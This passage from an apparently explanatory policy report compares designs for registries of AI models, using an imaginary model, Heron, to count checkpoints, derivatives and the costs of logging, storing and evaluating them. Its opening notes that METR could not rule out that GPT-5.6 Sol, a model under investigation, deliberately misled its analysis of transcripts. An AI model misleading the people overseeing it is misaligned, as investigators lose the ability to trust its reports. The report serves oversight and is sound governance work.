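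The companies also control most of the evidence. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, supplied the transcripts and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It didn't check OpenAI's own report, which it hadn't seen before publication. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the many long transcripts. It found no sign that Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading but couldn't rule it out.

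Regulators have more power to demand answers, but they too depend on what the companies recorded. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response. The companies have disclosed some embarrassing details, including the checkpoint that OpenAI found late. But if OpenAI didn't record which checkpoint each agent used in July, even a regulator may be unable to find out.

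## Registry designs and the number of entries each would need

Researchers outside the AI companies have published several designs for registries and internal reporting since 2024. The designs are mostly meant to tell governments which models exist and how risky they are. Few define what counts as one model, so a company that borrows one of these designs usually has to work out for itself how many entries it would need.

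### A national registry of model families

The most detailed proposal is for a government registry. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, would require a developer to register a model before giving the public access to it, if the model meets any of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It trained on at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² active parameters when it runs.
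- Its training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and it either trained mainly on data about a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or demonstrably makes dangerous work in that field easier.

Heron, an imaginary model with 250 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, meets none of the first three criteria. It would qualify only if tests showed it could help with something like cyberattacks. Its larger successor, Heron 2, would qualify on compute alone.

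McKernon and colleagues propose grouping models into families to avoid a full entry for every variant, much as the US drug regulator allows one registration to cover several strengths of the same medicine. They note that GPT-3 was a set of eight models when OpenAI published it, and that at least fifty could go under that name by 2024. A new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds the family's most capable version by, for example, 20 percent in size, training compute, amount of data or score on a test of dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer adds its name to the family's entry. A model deployed more than two years after the first registration starts a new family, because training methods will have improved.

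McKernon and colleagues concede that reliable tests of dangerous capability did not yet exist, so in practice the rule would have depended on size, compute and data. Removing a model's refusals or quantising it barely changes any of these, so the registry would list such versions only by name. It would not list a helpful-only version that stayed inside the company. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, but they think registering models during development would demand far more of governments and companies.

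The 20 percent rule can also miss gradual changes. If a version listed only by name can become the family's "most capable version", a developer could increase training compute by 15 percent five times, roughly doubling it, without submitting a full entry. Measuring from the last full entry would require a new full entry at the second step, when the total increase reaches 32 percent.

### Proposals for unreleased models

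More recent proposals cover models that companies use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a company write a system card before its staff start using a highly advanced system, and share it with those staff and selected government agencies. It gives no rule for when an update requires a new card. Its definition of a system includes the system's prompts and the databases the system searches, so on a strict reading a new prompt could create a new system.

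*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that a developer uses internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. The developer would disclose whether these models are fine-tuned or distilled variants of its public ones, which helps outsiders guess what safety training they have had. It would report every 90 days, or sooner after a "significant change", which the paper leaves to future work to define. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once but gave this a lower priority. Their proposal doesn't cover checkpoints that nobody uses for sensitive work.

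*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest rule for unreleased models. An internal system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released. It could do so because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with an unusual method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Helpful-only models are one of the paper's examples, so Heron's would be in scope even if its test scores matched those of the public version. Adding one tool or changing the system prompt would not normally bring a system into scope.

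If a company uses several similar models, Delaney and colleagues would let it report on the riskiest and explain why the same argument covers the others. This could save a lot of work, but the company still needs a list of all of them to know which is riskiest. They also warn that a series of short-lived variants can add up to a much riskier system even when each change looks minor, so they want a report every three months regardless.

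Regulators would find any of these rules hard to check. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that internal models have no release schedule to provide natural points for review. A company may fine-tune one every day, or split it into several variants that develop separately. Under the EU Code and the California and New York laws, the company largely decides which changes are important enough to report. New York requires large frontier developers to register themselves, but not their models. Kwon and Casper discuss the option of requiring companies to keep a continuous log of modifications, evaluations and incidents, which would be useful only if regulators had staff who could interpret it.

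Another approach is to assess the whole company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a company's software, hardware and governance together, because testing one component can give a misleading picture of the overall risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that was "entity-based rather than model-specific", in which four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test the strongest models they were using internally. Each company still had to identify those models, and a slightly weaker model with no refusals might not have been among them. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse once their assumptions stop being true, which requires a record of the versions the auditors examined.

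### Derivatives on Hugging Face

None of these proposals estimates how many models a developer holds. The best public figures on derivatives come from Hugging Face. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, traced the links between models there as of 3 February 2026 and found 61,386 base models with these derivatives:

| Type of derivative | Number | Average per base model |
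| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapters | 270,177 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 | 4.0 |
| Quantised copies | 124,908 | 2.0 |
| Merges | 14,455 | 0.2 |

That is an average of 10 to 11 derivatives per base model, but most models have few or none, while a small number have thousands. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the Chinese Qwen models' share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

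Few derivatives have descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a family of 147 models based on IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model has 18 direct derivatives, and the other 128 models all descend from two of those, both fine-tunes. In the larger network that Wei and colleagues mapped, only about 5 percent of derivatives have derivatives. A developer could therefore prioritize the few files that its staff build on, since a fault in one of them can spread to its descendants.

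These figures probably miss many derivatives. Wei and colleagues could identify a parent for only 29 percent of the 2.56 million models on the site. Some of the rest must be original, but others are derivatives whose makers didn't name the parent. The figures also leave out distilled models, which aren't among the four types in the table. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights.

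A developer's own store will look different from Hugging Face. Thousands of people work independently there, and several may quantise the same popular model in almost the same way, which a single company has little reason to do. People also tend to publish finished models, whereas a developer's store is full of intermediate checkpoints, failed trials and versions too dangerous to release. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could have far more adapters than the Hugging Face average. A developer also has the great advantage that it can record each file's parents automatically when it makes the file.

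### How many files Heron produces

Suppose the main stage of Heron's pre-training covers 15 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens. If each training step processes 16 million tokens and the software saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the number of checkpoints is

(15 × 10¹²) ÷ (16 × 10⁶) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 940.

The other 5 trillion tokens add about 310 more. These figures depend heavily on how often the software saves. The main stage would produce 3,750 files at the 4-billion-token spacing of Olmo 3 7B's public checkpoints, but only about 70 at the 210-billion-token spacing of Apertus 8B's.

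The rest of this inventory is invented, but it gives a sense of the proportions:

| Heron files | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training checkpoints | 1,250 |
| Post-training checkpoints, from 20 runs | 600 |
| Adapters | 40 |
| Specialised fine-tunes | 25 |
| Quantised copies | 15 |
| Merges | 10 |
| Distilled students | 5 |
| Helpful-only versions | 5 |
| Total | 1,950 |

About 95 percent of the files are checkpoints, and most of those will never be used except to recover from a crash. The files most likely to need a safety review are in the other 5 percent.

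### The costs of logging, storing and evaluating

Logging a file means recording its hash, parents, training data, settings and location. Software can do this whenever it saves a checkpoint. At 10 kilobytes per record, the log for all 1,950 files would take about 20 megabytes. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come from building the first inventory and reconciling its records, though they don't estimate how much staff time this would take. A developer that logs files from the start of a run would avoid much of that work.

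Keeping the weights costs more. Heron's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a full checkpoint, with everything needed to resume training, takes up about 3 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all 1,250 full pre-training checkpoints would cost $900,000 a year, while storing only their 16-bit weights would cost $150,000 a year. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly $34 million that chip time for Heron's training would cost at $2 an hour per chip, but each additional stored copy also increases the risk of theft.

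A developer can delete most of the weights and still keep all the records. If it kept the 16-bit weights of every tenth checkpoint, storage would cost $15,000 a year, and investigators would have 125 checkpoints from the run to examine. They couldn't rerun a deleted checkpoint, but its record would show what it descended from and how it had scored.

Evaluation costs vary much more widely. Suppose an automated hacking test has 1,600 tasks and Heron processes 20,000 tokens on each. If the chips run at 10 percent of their peak speed, the test takes about 45 chip-hours and costs $90, or about $170,000 for all 1,850 checkpoints. A full assessment also needs experts to try to bring out dangerous abilities and interpret the results. If that takes ten people two weeks, assessing all 1,950 files would take 39,000 person-weeks, or about 780 years of work. Delaney and colleagues would let a company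 reuse recent results from its most expensive evaluations if those results are still valid, which would reduce this figure considerably.

### Four designs compared

Suppose 12 versions of Heron are available to customers, and every full entry requires a new full assessment. The four designs then compare as follows:

| Design | Entries | Staff time for assessments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One entry per pre-training run | 1 | 20 weeks |
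| One entry per deployed version | 12 | 5 years |
| One entry per file | 1,950 | 780 years |
| Layered: every file logged, full records for some | 1,950 short, of which 60 have full records | 24 years |

With one entry per pre-training run, Heron's registry would treat the developer's work much as EU law does. It would be easy to maintain and would suit a list of legal duties. But it would hide the helpful-only versions and any misaligned specialised fine-tune under the released model's entry.

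Giving each deployed version its own entry would fix this for the models customers use, and the company already writes system cards for many of them. This design would leave out helpful-only versions, research models that only a few staff can use, and late pre-training checkpoints, which a thief could finish training at a fraction of the full cost. OpenAI's unnamed model in the Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of a model it would miss.

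A registry with one entry per file would include all of these. It could still miss a dangerous combination of files that are safe enough separately, such as a harmless adapter loaded onto a helpful-only base, because loading them together creates no new file. It would also miss a released model running with its filters switched off. The assessments would take 780 years, so in practice staff would write only a sentence or two for most entries.

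The layered registry logs every file automatically but requires a full record only for files that pass a cutoff, which must reflect safety training as well as capability. For Heron, the 60 full records might cover the 12 deployed versions, the 5 helpful-only versions, the 5 students, 8 checkpoints from the ends of training stages, and 30 other files whose purpose, training data or test scores raised concerns.

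This design could still miss a variant that looks ordinary in every automatic check. One of the 40 adapters might have been trained on data that seemed harmless and started giving dangerous advice in response to innocent questions. If the quick tests covered only hacking and refusals, the adapter would keep its short entry. The developer could lower this risk by adding a broader test of behavior, but would probably still miss some variants.

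The burden of a layered registry also depends on how precise its quick tests are. The 400-task hacking test has a false-alarm rate of about 11 percent, so running it on 1,850 checkpoints could lead to about 200 unnecessary assessments. Those would take about 80 years of staff time, far more than the 24 years in the table. The 1,600-task version would lead to almost none, so spending $170,000 on it is well worth it.

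### Objections to a layered registry

The automatic log may go unread, and documentation on Hugging Face gives some reason to expect this. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card, the page describing the model, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A company's log could similarly fill up with records that are technically complete but contain little useful information.

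I think the comparison is weaker than it looks, because people need a log mainly when they want to search it.

An investigator tracing every descendant of a faulty checkpoint needs accurate parent links and locations, which software records more reliably than busy staff do. The developer can also check the log by sampling it. If 19 of the 1,890 short entries (1 percent) should have had full records, a random check of 50 entries has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and a check of 200 has about an 88 percent chance.

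The more serious objection is that staff can choose labels that avoid review, and the people who know most about a new model are often the ones a review would delay. An engineer with a deadline might call a promising model an "experiment", or describe a helpful-only version as a tool for generating data. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about reports triggered by significant changes, because such reports rely on companies to monitor themselves and frequent triggers may tempt companies to rush.

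McKernon and colleagues faced the same problem with national registries, where a developer could save work by putting all its models in one family. They propose that every model in a family meet the requirements for its most dangerous member. The same rule would work inside a company. If Heron's helpful-only version shared an entry with the public model, the public model would need the helpful-only version's strict access controls, and the product team would soon ask for separate entries.

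The developer can also rely less on labels by basing the cutoff on facts that software records, such as a file's parents, its training data, whether its safety training was left out, and how many people can use it. A file with missing information could get a full review by default. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that a model is registered before using it, and a developer's serving software could similarly refuse to run any file whose record doesn't cover the intended use. An engineer could still mislabel the training data, but a vague label would then keep the model from running, not exempt it from review.
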